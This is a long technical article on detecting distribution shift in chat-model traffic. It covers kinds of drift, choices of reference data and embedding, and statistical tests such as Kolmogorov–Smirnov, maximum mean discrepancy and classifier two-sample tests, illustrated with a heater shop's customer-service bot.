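# Detecting distribution shift in deployed chat models

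## What shifts in a chat deployment, and what a detector can see

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a machine-learning system receives now and an earlier sample that its operator treats as normal. Statisticians have built tools to detect such shifts, called drift detectors, since factory control charts were introduced. Most of these tools take streams of numbers as input, but a chat model receives text, and its users can type anything. A company that runs a chat model would like a warning when conversations move toward requests the model handles badly, and drift detectors are an obvious way to provide one.

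Suppose the developers of a heater shop's customer-service bot wrote its instructions for questions about orders, deliveries and refunds, and tested it on those. Some months later, more and more customers ask whether fumes could explain their headaches, or whether they can sue over a burn. Company bots do answer such questions. In December 2025, a reporter for The Information's *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* asked the website bot of Glean, an AI search company, how much vodka to buy for a party, and the bot went on to answer requests for medical and legal advice about a guest who got hurt there. The reporter was testing the bot, so this example doesn't show how often real customers ask off-topic questions.

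Telling a chatbot to stay on its subject only partly helps. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) used written instructions to turn general models into 21 narrow assistants, then asked them 3,351 plainly off-topic factual questions. Three of the larger models failed to refuse 12.24% of the English questions on average, ranging from under 1% for Qwen-3 (235B) to about 30% for Llama-3.3 (70B).

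The shop's logs from its first months could serve as reference data, the sample of messages or conversations that a detector treats as normal. Compared with these logs, the medical and legal questions are a distribution shift, and because the shift develops over time, it is also drift. The questions may also fall in a poorly covered region, a kind of request with few examples in the data that the model's makers trained or tested it on. But not every shift leads into such a region. A rush of questions about gift wrapping in December also changes the traffic, and the bot may handle them all. In *Failing Loudly*, a study of shift detection on images, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) remark that distributions shift constantly in practice and that the changes are often benign.

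### Inputs and right answers

Write X for a customer's message and Y for the right answer to it. P(X) is the distribution of inputs: how probable each kind of message is. P(Y|X) is the distribution of right answers given the input. Together they make up the joint distribution,

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X),

and either factor can change while the other stays put, as Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning under Concept Drift*, set out. Stream learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with data arriving piece by piece, uses "concept drift" for any change over time in the joint distribution. It calls a change in P(X) alone "virtual drift" and a change in P(Y|X) "real drift".

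The change in inputs may be harmful even though it is called "virtual". Suppose the shop's bot answers 96% of order questions correctly but only 60% of medical and legal ones, and medical and legal questions grow from 1% of the traffic to 10%. Overall accuracy falls from 95.6% to 92.4%, even though neither the model nor the right answers have changed.

Suppose instead that the shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14. Customers keep asking about refunds in the same words and at the same rate. If those questions make up 8% of the traffic and the bot still answers "30 days", accuracy drops by nearly 8 percentage points overnight, but P(X) is unchanged.

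New York City had a similar problem with MyCity, a chatbot it launched in October 2023 to advise business owners. The city's minimum wage rose from $15 to $16 at the start of 2024, according to AP's *New York rings in 2024 with a pay bump* (2024). That April the bot was still giving the minimum wage as $15, according to Allen's Reuters report, *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws*. Stale information probably caused the error, but this isn't certain, because the bot also told shops they could refuse cash, which a city law had forbidden since 2020. The city had taken the bot down by February 2026, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

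Many medical answers change over time. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of the drug sacituzumab govitecan. The 2024 European urology guideline advised doctors to consider it for some patients with advanced urothelial cancer, and the 2025 edition dropped that advice. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) collected 512 medical questions whose answers had changed and found that eight popular models did better on the older answers. Giving a model the new text only partly solves the problem. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models both the old recommendation and the evidence from the updated guideline, for 1,709 revisions. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the revisions and fully incorporated 77.9% of them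 into its advice.

A detector that reads only the messages cannot catch any of this. If P(X) is the same before and after the change, the old and new messages come from the same distribution, and the detector will raise alarms exactly as often as if nothing had happened. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) gives an equivalent definition, under which data drift if and only if they are statistically dependent on time. In a chat deployment, this means the inputs have drifted when the text of a message carries some information about when the customer sent it. "How long do I have to return this?" carries no such information. Customers who lose a refund may come back to complain, and a surge in complaints does change P(X), but by then the bot has been giving wrong answers for a while.

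### Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

Drift also differs in its timing. A product recall can fill the shop's chat with injury questions in an afternoon, which is sudden drift. Gradual drift builds up over weeks or months, and recurring drift goes away and comes back. (Stream learning often draws a finer line, keeping "gradual" for a period in which old and new kinds of data alternate and "incremental" for a smooth slide from one to the other.)

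*It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found all three patterns in 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. Programming ranked above games on weekdays and below them at weekends. Conversations about relationships surged on Valentine's Day. Between January and September, programming became less popular as a topic, while society, culture and history became more popular.

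Gradual drift can come from new people or from existing users with new habits. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Bing Copilot from April to September 2024 and found that the drift came mostly from new people. Changes across the whole population were about three times as large as changes within individuals, because newcomers differed from earlier adopters. By contrast, *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that its participants' own habits changed, with their range of topics widening steadily between May 2024 and mid-2025. The shop may need a different bot if it has a new group of customers, but may only need a new help page if its existing customers are asking new things.

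### Three questions that "drift detection" runs together

To tell whether the traffic as a whole has changed, a detector compares a window of recent observations with the reference data. The standard tool is a two-sample test, which assesses whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. The test detects shifts more reliably with a larger window. Suppose injury questions made up 1% of the reference data and now make up 3% of the traffic. In a window of 1,000 messages, the old rate predicts about 10 such questions, give or take three, so 30 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. In a window of 50, the expected count rises only from 0.5 to 1.5, which is too small a difference for any test to detect reliably. A result for the whole window also doesn't show whether a particular message is unusual. Rabanser and colleagues note that their method cannot decide whether any given sample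 is in or out of the reference distribution.

*Is this message unlike the reference?* The detector compares a single message with the reference data and returns an outlier score, which measures how far the message lies from them (many papers call it an out-of-distribution score). This score may not show whether the traffic as a whole has shifted. One message in Icelandic will probably score high at an English-language shop even though the traffic hasn't changed. The thirtieth headache question of the day will score low because the reference data already contain headache questions, even though their share has tripled. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point that many detectors measure whether an input's features lie far from those of the training data, which is not the same as whether the input came from a different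 distribution. For example, a classifier that has learned only what separates cats from trucks may have no feature that separates cats from dogs.

A detector can also check whether a conversation has moved away from where it began, using the opening as the baseline and the turns so far as the data. There are usually few turns to work with. In the sample of daily Bing Copilot traffic that Hicke and Tomlinson drew, a conversation averaged about four and a half messages, counting the model's replies. By this measure, a customer who opens with chest pain and stays on it has not moved, while one who asks for a delivery date and ends up describing chest pain has moved a long way, even if the shop sees such conversations every week and neither the traffic nor any one message is unusual.

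### How to score a detector

A false alarm is an alarm raised when nothing has changed. For a detector that scores single messages, it is an alarm on a message that belongs to the reference distribution. A streaming detector updates with each new observation and decides each time whether to raise an alarm, so it is also judged by its detection delay and average run length. Detection delay is the number of observations between a change and the alarm. Average run length is the mean number of observations before a false alarm. At 2,000 messages a day, an average run length of 10,000 means a false alarm about every five days.

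Lowering a detector's alarm threshold shortens the delay in catching a change, but also shortens the run length before a false alarm. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, illustrate this with a simulated stream of noisy numbers whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, too little to see on a plot. With the threshold at 2, their detector caught the change 60 observations after it occurred. A threshold of 1 would have caught it sooner, but would also have set off a false alarm at observation 112.

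Papers on single-message detection mostly report AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs, a standard distance score had an AUROC of 0.537.

### Why chat is a hard case for stream learning

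The largest family of drift detectors in the review by Lu and colleagues tracks a model's error rate, which can't be computed without the right answers. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), working at American Express, point out in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* that much of the research assumes these answers arrive immediately after each prediction. In a chat they rarely arrive at all. Paying people to grade conversations gives a weaker signal than one might expect. When Hicke and Tomlinson had two people judge whether conversations had completed the user's task, the two agreed on 62% of the sample. Some detectors don't need right answers, but they are prone to false alarms, according to *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017).

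Statistical tests need numbers, so the operator usually turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings get embeddings that are close together. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) found sizeable shifts in real prompts. They explain that measuring these shifts takes indirect methods because language is high-dimensional, sparse and dependent on context, and nobody knows the true distribution of texts to check a measurement against. Rabanser and colleagues point out that compressing inputs into fewer numbers can give many different inputs the same representation, which can hide a real shift from the test, though they expect this to be rare when nobody is trying to cause it. Labelled data for testing detectors on text is also scarce. Garcia, Abilio and colleagues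 (2023) reviewed 48 papers in *Concept Drift Adaptation in Text Stream Mining Settings* and found one dataset with labelled drifts, which marked swings of sentiment during a soccer match.

Messages also depend on one another, whereas the basic theory that Xie and colleagues present assumes independent observations. "And the blue one?" makes sense only after the message before it. The dependence also extends across conversations, because a user's habits barely change, as Hicke and Tomlinson found. If the 30 injury questions in the shop's window came from three customers, they are closer to three pieces of evidence than to 30, and a test that counts them as 30 will raise more false alarms than its designer intended.

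Finally, the operator may not know what the model was trained on. Seegmiller and Preum define prompt shift relative to the prompts a model saw during fine-tuning. They could measure this shift because they had fine-tuned the models themselves. A shop that rents a model from an AI company doesn't have those prompts, so it has to compare new ones with its own logs or test questions. A prompt's distance from these doesn't reliably predict whether the model will handle it badly. The AI company may have trained the model on thousands of legal questions, in which case an alarm about legal questions missing from the shop's logs means little. The logs may also be full of a request that the bot has always got wrong, and a detector that treats the logs as normal won't flag it.

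## Choosing the reference data and turning conversations into numbers

A drift detector measures how far new conversations are from its reference data, so an alarm means only that the traffic differs from the data the operator chose. Before running any test, the operator has to decide which messages count as normal and how to turn a message or a conversation into numbers.

### Three candidates for "normal"

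The obvious choices for reference data are the prompts used to fine-tune the model, the prompts used to evaluate it, and recent traffic, such as last month's. Seegmiller and Preum compared 1,000 fine-tuning prompts with 1,000 later prompts in each of their settings. Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's cloud service for running models, lets customers choose between training data and recent production data, and its standard set-up uses recent production data. Elsewhere, Microsoft treats drift from the training data as a proxy for lost accuracy, and drift from an earlier period as a more general check. *Why Relying on Training Data for ML Monitoring Can Trick You*, from the monitoring vendor NannyML, calls using training data the most common mistake in choosing a reference. There seems to be no published comparison of the three on chat traffic, so the choice has to rest on reasoning.

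Suppose home batteries become popular, and customers of the heater shop start asking whether they can run a heater from one. The shop got no such questions in February, but they make up 3% of messages in March and again in April. The AI company fine-tuned the model on thousands of questions about home electrics. The shop tested its bot only on orders, deliveries and refunds. A detector that scores single messages would then behave as follows:

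| Reference data | Battery questions in March | Battery questions in April |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning prompts | not flagged | not flagged |
| The shop's test questions | flagged | flagged |
| Last month's traffic | flagged | not flagged |

If the reference is the fine-tuning prompts, a lack of flags means that the model was trained on similar questions, though nobody at the shop has checked its answers. If the reference is the test questions, battery questions raise flags until someone adds some to the test set, which is probably what the shop wants. If the reference is last month's traffic, the flags stop in April because March's messages are now the reference, even if the bot answers every battery question wrongly.

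A reference that moves forward each month can also hide gradual drift. If injury questions grow from 1% of traffic to 1.5% in a month, the expected count in a window of 1,000 messages rises from 10 to 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If they keep growing by half a percentage point a month, they make up 7% of traffic after a year, and a comparison with the original month would clearly show the change.

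The fine-tuning set and the test questions also have problems as references. Order questions fill most of the shop's traffic but probably little of a general fine-tuning set, so a test comparing whole batches of traffic with that set would raise an alarm every day. Test questions that staff wrote in full sentences may differ from customers' hurried messages only in style, and drawing the questions from real traffic would help. An operator could reasonably run two detectors, one that uses well-answered test questions as its reference to find untested requests, and one that uses recent traffic to catch sudden breaks.

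The direction of the comparison can matter too. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes measures that respond to new kinds of input from measures that respond to vanished ones. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, for example, adds up q × ln(q/p) over all kinds of request, where q is a kind's share of current traffic and p its share of the reference. A kind of request that grows from 0.1% to 3% adds 0.03 × ln 30, or about 0.10, while one that shrinks from 3% to 0.1% contributes only about −0.003. If the operator swaps p and q, these contributions are reversed, and the kind that shrank dominates.

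Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, found that as few as 30 reference examples of normal data gave their detector effective control over false alarms. But a random sample of 30 messages will miss a type of customer request that makes up 1% of traffic about 74% of the time, and an outlier score based on that sample may treat the request as new.

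### How much of the conversation to embed

The simplest unit to turn into numbers is a single message. This keeps an odd request separate from the messages around it, but loses what the customer said earlier. For example, "Is that normal?" looks routine even when the previous message described headaches and a smell of gas.

Users often state much of what they want before their last message. Tannenbaum (2026), in *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, analysed 670 commercial conversations and 7,463 from PRISM, a public research dataset. The last user message contained a median of about 36% of the distinct content words the user had typed in the conversation, mostly because a single message is much shorter than a whole conversation. In 50% of the commercial conversations and 45% of the PRISM ones, the last message left out a detail the user had mentioned earlier, such as a budget, a location or a comparison.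 This happened in more than 70% of conversations with at least five user messages. Tannenbaum works at an AI-search company and detected these details with keyword rules, which will miss some.

Embedding the last few turns together restores some of this context. *Beyond More Context* (2025) argues for this approach because the same words can express different intents at different points in a conversation. However, each message then affects several overlapping observations, which makes them even less independent than before.

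A whole transcript includes all the context but dilutes each part of it. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, worked out by how much, for the simple case in which a text's embedding is the average of its sentences' embeddings. If a text has k sentences and C_pair is the average distance between two of them, then the average distance between the text's embedding and its sentences is

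C_mean = 1 − √(1 − ((k − 1)/k) × C_pair).

Distance here is one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The average of a group of sentence embeddings represents each sentence less well when the sentences are more varied. Embedding models don't simply average sentences, but when Gao and colleagues embedded groups of ten sentences from scientific papers as single texts, the two distances still rose together, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

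Suppose a customer sends nine near-identical messages about a delivery and one about chest pain, whose embedding is at right angles to the others. The chest-pain message alone is at a cosine distance of 1 from the delivery messages, but the average of all ten is only 0.006 from them, so a detector that compares whole transcripts would almost certainly classify the conversation as routine.

Comparing whole transcripts can also miss a conversation that goes wrong without changing its subject. In *DialFork* (Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues, 2026), two language models played customer and agent in 2,134 service conversations. The researchers then replayed each conversation 16 times, making the agent depart from its instructions in one of four ways, starting at one of four points. Earlier departures leave more of the conversation off course, so a good distance measure should rank the four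 starting points in order. Comparing embeddings of whole transcripts scored between 0.52 and 0.75, depending on the embedding model, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with that order. Averaging the embeddings of separate turns scored higher with all seven models. The best method matched each turn with its closest counterpart in the other conversation and scored between 0.81 and 0.85.

Long transcripts may exceed an embedding model's input limit. Embedding software usually drops text past the limit, so the end of the conversation would be lost. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised chat models, prepared five versions of each conversation: each side's first message, all of each side's messages, and the full exchange. The longer versions often exceeded a small embedding model's limit of 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so the researchers switched to a model with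 a limit of 8,191.

Another option is to have a language model summarise what the customer wants and embed the summary. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* (2025) groups conversations by such summaries. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (2026) first splits each conversation into separate concerns, so that a delivery complaint and a report of a burn in the same chat count as two items. Summaries remove greetings, typos and repetition, but they can also remove an unusual detail that matters. A change in the summarising model may also look like a change in the customers.

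The operator also has to decide whether to include the bot's replies. For its distance comparisons, *PRISM-X* used only the users' messages, to capture how people write without mixing in generated text. This makes sense for detecting input drift, because a detector that includes replies may raise an alarm when the AI company updates the model and its replies get longer, even if customers are asking the same things as before. But leaving the replies out hides the bot's mistakes. In one of Burdisso and colleagues' examples, the agent announces that it has booked an apartment viewing before asking which apartment, and the customer replies "What?! Which one?!" A detector that used only the customer's messages could pick up only the complaint. Running separate detectors on the users' messages and the bot's replies would make it easier to tell where a change came from.

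### Choosing an embedding model

*Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text* (Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues, 2023) reports an early comparison. Four of the five authors worked at Fiddler AI, which sells monitoring software, and the method they tested was part of its product. The study used posts from online newsgroups, comments tagged with the demographic groups they mention, and Amazon food reviews. The researchers created artificial drift in the posts and comments by drawing more or fewer texts from chosen categories. For the reviews, they compared later years with 2006 and 2007.

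The researchers tested six ways of turning text into numbers, called embeddings. TF-IDF counts words and gives more weight to rare ones, and Word2Vec assigns each word a fixed vector. The other four were the language models BERT, Universal Sentence Encoder, and OpenAI's Ada-001 and Ada-002. They reduced every embedding to 300 numbers, sorted the baseline texts into ten clusters, and measured how much each cluster's share of the texts changed. They called an embedding sensitive if this measure of drift responded strongly to a known shift.

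Word2Vec did poorly on all three datasets. TF-IDF and BERT did well in some cases and badly in others. Universal Sentence Encoder and the two OpenAI models all did well, but none was consistently the best. These experiments compared drift values and did not count false alarms, so they can't show how reliable an alarm would be.

Gupta and colleagues also reported lessons from 18 months of use. One customer, an online design platform, monitored the queries people typed into its search bar. The system used 500,000 queries as a baseline and compared each day's queries with it for two and a half months, covering 1.3 million more. Drift rose in the fifth week and stayed high. Most of it came from one cluster of queries that were gibberish or not in English, and it occurred because the platform's own software had changed how it processed such queries. The researchers also learned that customers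 wanted more than a drift value and an alert, so they added sample texts, distinctive words for each cluster, and a two-dimensional map of the data.

Newer embeddings are better overall, but no single one is best on all kinds of text. *Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) tested 33 combinations of embedding model and pooling method on 12 datasets, each of which treats some categories of text as normal and others as anomalies, and averaged the results over ten detectors. Embeddings from large language models ranked first and second on every dataset, but OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large had an AUROC of 0.92 on news topics and only 0.65 on spam text messages. When the normal texts were positive film reviews and the anomalies were negative ones, no combination averaged above 0.57. A monitor that uses embeddings might therefore miss customers who start writing angrily about the same deliveries. In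 a smaller test on the film reviews, a language model that was shown normal examples and asked to score new texts reached 0.73, against 0.55 for the best embedding method. Across all 12 datasets, though, this approach did much worse than embeddings.

Changing the kind of representation can reverse a conclusion. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared how much writing by people and by language models drifts over time. The people's writing drifted more in at least two thirds of matched pairs when measured with sentence embeddings, but in only about a quarter when measured with TF-IDF. Swapping one sentence-embedding model for another didn't change the direction of the result. *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (2023) avoids choosing a single representation by measuring drift in vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning separately.

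Zhou and colleagues describe a related trade-off. A narrow measure detects the shift its designer expected but may miss others, while a broad one covers more shifts but is less sensitive to each. Instead of embeddings, they used yes-or-no concepts proposed by a language model. For the shop, one such concept might be "mentions an injury". When the real shift involved only a few of these concepts, this method detected it fastest.

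None of these comparisons used customer chats with known drift. An operator can run such a test by applying the Fiddler procedure to its own logs, adding known numbers of injury questions to ordinary traffic. The operator can then see which representation's drift value responds soonest, and how much that value varies when nothing has been added.

### Pooling and dimensions

Most embedding models compute a vector for each token and pool these into one. Mean pooling averages them, so a short phrase has little effect on the vector for a long message, just as one message has little effect on the vector for a whole transcript. Another method uses only the vector of a marker at the end of the text. Xiao and Fan found that this usually worked better than averaging. With one version of LLaMA-2, it raised the average AUROC on spam from 0.79 to 0.91, but a version of LLaMA-3 did better with the mean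 on abstracts of scientific papers (0.64 against 0.56). A detector can also learn from the reference data how much weight to give each token.

Embeddings often contain a thousand numbers or more, and some operators reduce them before testing. This may lose little sensitivity, since Gupta and colleagues found little improvement beyond about 256 numbers. *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (2023) reduced embeddings to two numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Five of six models still clearly separated two sets of tweets that looked alike on the surface, but those sets were already suspected of differing. If the shop fits the reduction to logs without medical questions, those logs may vary too little along the direction that separates medical questions from product questions for the reduction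 to keep it.

Seldon's documentation example *Text drift detection on IMDB movie reviews* notes that a test on pretrained embeddings is not strictly a test for a change in the inputs, because the embedding model's training also affects the result.

### When the embedding model changes

Replacing the embedding model makes the stored reference embeddings useless for comparison with new ones. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) explains that embeddings from different models, or from two versions of one model, can differ in length, geometry and distribution. If the shop embedded February's messages with the old model and March's with the new one, then compared them, it would get an alarm even if customers had sent the same messages in both months.

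Any alarm threshold based on raw distances also becomes invalid. Gao and colleagues embedded the same sentences with three popular models, and the average distance between sentences was about 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 respectively. A distance of 0.3 would be unusually large under the first model and unusually small under the third. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) handles a similar difficulty by comparing drift within a collection of web text with the distance between different collections. The shop could likewise compare drift in its conversations with the distance between two random halves of its reference data, and with the distance between order questions and complaints.

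Companies that run large search systems have looked for ways to keep their old embeddings. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) reports that moving to a new version often took months or even quarters. In *Drift-Adapter*, Vejendla (2025) trained a small layer that converts new embeddings into the old format and recovered 95–99% of the search performance of a full re-embedding. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) argues that such reuse only postpones the work. Reuse is also riskier for drift detection than for search, because search only has to find the right neighbours, while a two-sample test on thousands of messages might flag the converter's small systematic errors as a shift.

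A drift reference is usually small enough to embed again. A month of the shop's traffic, at 2,000 messages a day and 50 tokens each, comes to 3 million tokens. Embedding them would cost between 6 and 39 cents at the OpenAI prices listed in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*. But this requires the original text. If the shop kept only the embeddings, perhaps for privacy, it has to run the old and new embedding models in parallel until it has collected a new reference.

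An operator may not know that the embedding model has changed. Burdisso and colleagues preferred an openly available language model for generating their conversations partly because closed models can change while keeping the same name, and the same could happen with a hosted embedding model. A simple precaution is to embed the same few hundred sentences every day. If their embeddings move, the model or the software around it has changed.

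## Testing whether a batch of traffic has changed

Suppose the heater shop has embedded 1,000 messages from its reference data and 1,000 from this week, and wants to know whether its traffic has changed. A two-sample test reduces the two sets to one number, the test statistic, which tends to be larger when the distributions differ. It then computes the p-value, the probability of a statistic at least that large if the traffic hasn't changed. The detector raises an alarm if the p-value is below a significance level chosen in advance. At the usual level of 5%, about one in twenty tests on unchanged traffic will raise a false alarm. The test's power is the probability of an alarm when the traffic has changed, and it depends heavily on the kind of change.

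### Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, one dimension at a time

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two sets of single numbers. For every value z, it takes the fraction of old numbers at or below z, F_old(z), and the fraction of new numbers at or below z, F_new(z). The statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|.

The operator runs one such test for each dimension of the embedding. With 768 dimensions and a 5% level, about 38 of the tests would be significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. The detector then raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/768, or about 0.000065.

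Rabanser and colleagues were surprised to find that such a strict threshold didn't greatly reduce power. When they used principal component analysis to reduce images to 32 numbers, KS tests on 1,000 new images detected 54% of their simulated shifts, and a test that used all the dimensions jointly detected 55%. KS tests detected 70% when applied to the output probabilities of a classifier already trained to label the images. A shop that has a classifier for sorting messages into orders, deliveries and refunds could run KS tests on its probabilities too.

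Testing each dimension separately misses changes in how the dimensions vary together. Suppose two dimensions always have the same sign in the reference data and opposite signs in the new messages. If each dimension's own distribution stays the same, no KS test on a single dimension can detect the change.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses all the dimensions at once. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it through a kernel, a function that measures how similar two points are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

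k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The squared MMD is then estimated as

MMD² = mean k(old, old′) + mean k(new, new′) − 2 × mean k(old, new),

where the first two means leave out each message's similarity to itself. If old messages have an average similarity of 0.40 to each other, new messages 0.38 to each other, and old and new messages 0.35 across the two sets, then MMD² is 0.40 + 0.38 − 0.70 = 0.08. If nothing has changed, the three averages are about equal and the estimate is close to zero. With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so with enough data the test can detect any change in the embeddings, including the change of signs that KS tests miss.

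The operator can use a permutation test to find out how large a value chance alone would produce. The test pools the 2,000 messages, then repeatedly shuffles the "old" and "new" labels at random and recomputes MMD², perhaps 1,000 times. The detector raises an alarm if the real value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones. The similarities between messages don't change when the labels do, so the computer has to calculate them only once.

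Thresholds from formulas are quicker but less reliable. Gretton and colleagues derived one that is valid for any distribution, but it is very cautious. With 1,000 messages on each side, messages from a new region would have to make up about a tenth of the traffic to exceed it, even if they were nothing like the old ones. Other formulas are approximations that can fail on text. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) tested a statistic that counts how often the nearest neighbour of a reference text is another reference text. On embeddings of scientific abstracts, the formula's false-alarm rate strayed from the intended 5%, and shuffling the labels brought it close to that.

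Shuffling individual messages treats them as independent, so the test gives extra false alarms when one customer sends several. The shop could instead shuffle by customer, keeping each person's messages together.

Fitting a representation to the reference data can also cause false alarms, because it can make new texts look slightly different whatever their subject. This probably happened in *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction* (Sodar and Sekseria, 2023), which compared a reference set of 15,000 news articles, none about sports, with sets of 5,000 articles that contained between 0% and 100% sports. With most representations, both KS and MMD detected a shift when 10% of the articles were about sports. But when the representation was word counts reduced to fewer dimensions, MMD's average p-value was 0.00 even with no sports added, when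 it should have been about 0.5. Rabanser and colleagues avoided this problem by fitting their reductions to separate data.

MMD also requires much more computation for large samples, because it compares every pair of messages. Two sets of 1,000 contain about 2 million pairs, and two sets of 100,000 contain about 20 billion. In speed tests by Zakharov and colleagues, MMD ran out of graphics-card memory at smaller sample sizes than the nearest-neighbour tests did. One shortcut approximates the kernel with a few hundred random features, so computation grows only in proportion to the number of messages. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) tested this shortcut with 500 random features on synthetic 768-dimensional embeddings, and the approximation led to the same decisions as exact MMD in all three scenarios.

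The choice of bandwidth can determine whether MMD detects a change. The usual default sets the bandwidth, σ, to the median distance between messages. Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, altered windows of 200 text embeddings by making them less diverse and then restoring their original mean and covariance exactly. On these windows, MMD had an AUROC of 0.60 with the default bandwidth and 1.00 when σ was a quarter of the default or less. A wide kernel treats nearby points as nearly identical, so it responds weakly when they are rearranged within a small region.

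In further experiments, Kaleche replaced a few percent of each window with a compact blob of known radius. The best bandwidth was usually close to that radius, with a median ratio of 1.12 over 26 measurements, though individual ratios ranged from 0.65 to 4.07. An operator who doesn't know how large the next change will be can run the test at several bandwidths and correct for the extra tests.

### A classifier that tells old messages from new

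If a classifier can learn to tell this week's messages from the reference messages, the two sets must differ. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, turn this idea into a test with five steps:

1. Label the old messages 0 and the new ones 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the labels.
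4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out set.
5. Compare that accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing.

If nothing has changed, the number of correct answers follows the same distribution as the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. With 1,000 held-out messages, accuracy should be 50%, give or take 1.6 percentage points, so the detector raises an alarm above about 52.6%. The power is approximately

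Φ((ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²)),

where ε is how far the classifier's true accuracy exceeds one half, n is the number of held-out messages, z is 1.645 for a 5% significance level, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 1,000 held-out messages, a classifier whose true accuracy is 55% detects the change 94% of the time, but one whose true accuracy is 52% detects it only 35% of the time.

Training on more messages can raise ε but lowers n. This trade-off matters most when the sample is small. In experiments by Rabanser and colleagues, the classifier test detected 21% of shifts with 100 new images, while KS tests on the same images, reduced by principal component analysis, detected 36%. With 10,000 images, the classifier test detected 67% and the KS tests detected 63%.

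Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared machine-learning conference papers across five pairs of subjects, such as neuroscience and deep learning. With 138 to 394 held-out papers, a small neural network detected the difference in every trial for all five pairs. MMD's detection rate ranged from 88% to 100%. These comparisons replaced one subject entirely with another, which is a much larger change than a shop would normally see in a week.

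A classifier also shows where the difference lies, since the operator can read the messages it most confidently labels as new. But the difference it finds may be trivial. When Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained classifiers to tell real photographs from generated ones, the classifiers were almost always right, however realistic the images looked, because the generator left a faint checkerboard pattern in the pixels. Similarly, a classifier that reads raw chat text could learn that a new version of the shop's app adds a space to the end of each message. Embedding the messages first would probably remove some of these clues, as passing the images through a network trained on natural photographs did for Lopez-Paz and Oquab.

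### Histograms over clusters

The operator can also group messages and compare the groups' sizes. One way is to cluster the reference embeddings, as Fiddler's monitoring product does, so that the groups form where messages occur. The detector then assigns each new message to its nearest cluster and compares each cluster's share of the new messages with its share of the reference messages. Dividing the embedding space into a regular grid doesn't work, because cutting each of 768 dimensions in two already gives 2⁷⁶⁸ boxes, nearly all of them empty.

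The measure used for the comparison matters. Gretton and colleagues show that one simple form of MMD, applied to counts, is the sum of squared differences between the shares. A rise from 1% to 3% then counts exactly as much as a rise from 40% to 42%, although the first is much less likely to occur by chance. Pearson's chi-squared statistic corrects for this by dividing each squared difference by the expected count:

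X² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected.

Suppose 10 messages in a window of 1,000 are expected to fall in the injury cluster, but 30 do. That cluster adds 20²/10 = 40 to the chi-squared statistic. The same excess of 20 messages in an order cluster, where 400 are expected, adds only 20²/400 = 1. With ten clusters whose reference shares are known precisely, the 5% threshold is about 16.9, so the injury cluster alone would trigger an alarm.

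Seegmiller and Preum used a related measure, MAUVE, on prompts that real users sent to OpenAI's models. MAUVE groups embeddings into clusters and scores the divergence between the two batches' histograms over those clusters. A lower score means a larger shift. The score averaged 0.54 between earlier and later prompts, and 0.05 between prompts from different places, such as California and Tokyo. Of the four measures they compared, MAUVE most clearly separated these shifts from random splits of the data. The score has no built-in false-alarm rate, but an operator can set a threshold by shuffling the batch labels, as with MMD.

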